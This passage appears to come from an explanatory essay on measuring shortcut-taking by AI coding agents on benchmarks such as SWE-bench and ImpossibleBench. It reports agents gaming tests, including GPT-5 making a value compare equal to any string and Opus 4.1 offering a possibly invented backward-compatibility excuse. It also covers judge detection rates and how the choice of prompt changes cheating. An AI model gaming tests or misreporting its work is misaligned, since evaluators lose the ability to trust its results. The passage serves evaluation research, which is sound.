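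Rajan withdrew the inference in a later version of the audit. When the weak-test label was randomly assigned to tasks, a difference of this size appeared 8% of the time, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 10 points.

Three of the 14 tasks were also wrongly labeled as having weak tests. On these tasks, every passing patch that Claude had written to be wrong was in fact the same as the developers' fix. Without these three tasks, the difference falls to 7.6 points. Agents may do well on such tasks because they remember the solution. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short hint about one of the three, which concerns how Django handles login attempts without a username, and the model reproduced the fix.

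Adjusting for developers' ratings of difficulty removed almost half of the raw 25.64-point difference, and a finer measure of difficulty might remove more. Rajan had good reason not to use the agents' solve rates as that measure, since weak tests would raise them too.

Auditing more tasks would be the best remedy. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, auditing all 500 would reduce it from about 10 points to 3. But even a well-established difference would not measure shortcuts, because weak tests also accept honest mistakes.

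### Tasks that only a shortcut can pass

To estimate how well a judge detects shortcuts, researchers need known examples. Human reviewers can identify them, but they have to decide in each case what the agent was doing. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided most of this work in *ImpossibleBench* by using impossible tasks, which agents can pass only by taking a shortcut. They told agents to follow the instructions whenever the tests contradicted them.

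The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified, either by changing a single expected result, for example from 2 to 3, or by adding a check that contradicted an existing one, so that no ordinary program could satisfy both. They ran the altered SWE-bench tests on the reference patch and on an empty patch, and discarded any version that either patch passed. This removed 8.8% of the versions with one changed result and 3.4% of those with a contradiction, which left 349 tasks. They did not check the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks this way because LiveCodeBench did not come with standard solutions.

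Every pass on these tasks can serve as a known case of a shortcut, so the share that a judge flags is an estimate of *s*. Zhong and colleagues gave transcripts of these passes to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On LiveCodeBench, the judges caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts. On the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files, Sonnet caught 42% to 50% and Opus 57% to 65%. Suppose a judge flags 20% of an agent's passes and never raises a false alarm. The LiveCodeBench rates would imply that about 23% of the passes involved a shortcut, and the SWE-bench rates would imply 31% to 48%.

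The false-alarm rate *f* is harder to obtain. The judges also read 2,300 passes on SWE-bench tasks whose tests the researchers had not altered. But when the researchers checked some of the flagged transcripts, most did contain cheating, so the flag rate on these tasks is only an upper limit on *f*. Using it as *f* to correct the same passes would make *q* and *f* equal, and the formula would give a shortcut rate of zero whatever the agents had done. To measure *f*, reviewers still have to establish which ordinary passes are honest.

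The estimate of *s* also covers only the kinds of shortcut that impossible tasks allow. Copying the developers' fix is useless on these tasks because the reference patch fails. Some of the tricks that do work on them would rarely be needed on other tasks. On one Django task, the altered test expected a value to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object that counted as equal to any string. How often a judge catches tricks like this is a poor guide to how often it will catch an agent copying a fix from GitHub, so copied fixes need their own sample of known cases.

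### Intent and behaviour on other tasks

Even when researchers know that an agent passed improperly, they may not know why. One altered task asked the agent to replace two outdated option names with new ones in the part of Django that connects to MySQL, a database system. The test contradicted this by requiring the old option to take priority when both old and new were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did what the test required and said it was preserving backward compatibility. The judge accepted this explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Opus had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

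Changing an agent's options can provide better evidence than its explanations. The researchers gave agents a way to stop and refer a faulty task to a person. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Opus 4.1. An agent has to notice a conflict to report it, so GPT-5 and o3 could probably recognise the problem in many of the cases where they had cheated. This is evidence of awareness but not of an attempt to deceive, because without the new option the agents had to keep submitting solutions, and GPT-5 openly stated the purpose of its string trick in a code comment.

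The size of a gap does not show what caused it, because it would be the same whether the agent misread the task, guessed at what the tests checked or tried to mislead the evaluator.

A gap on one set of tasks also doesn't predict what the agent will do on another. In the version with a single changed result, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The software around the model also differed, with more tools available for SWE-bench, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference. Agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier SWE-bench tasks than on those of harder ones, the opposite of what one would expect if they cheated mainly when a problem was too hard.

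The instructions mattered just as much. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a strict one that told it to stop and point out faulty tests. On the original, solvable problems, the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to performance, so a developer comparing only ordinary scores would have had no reason to prefer the strict prompt.
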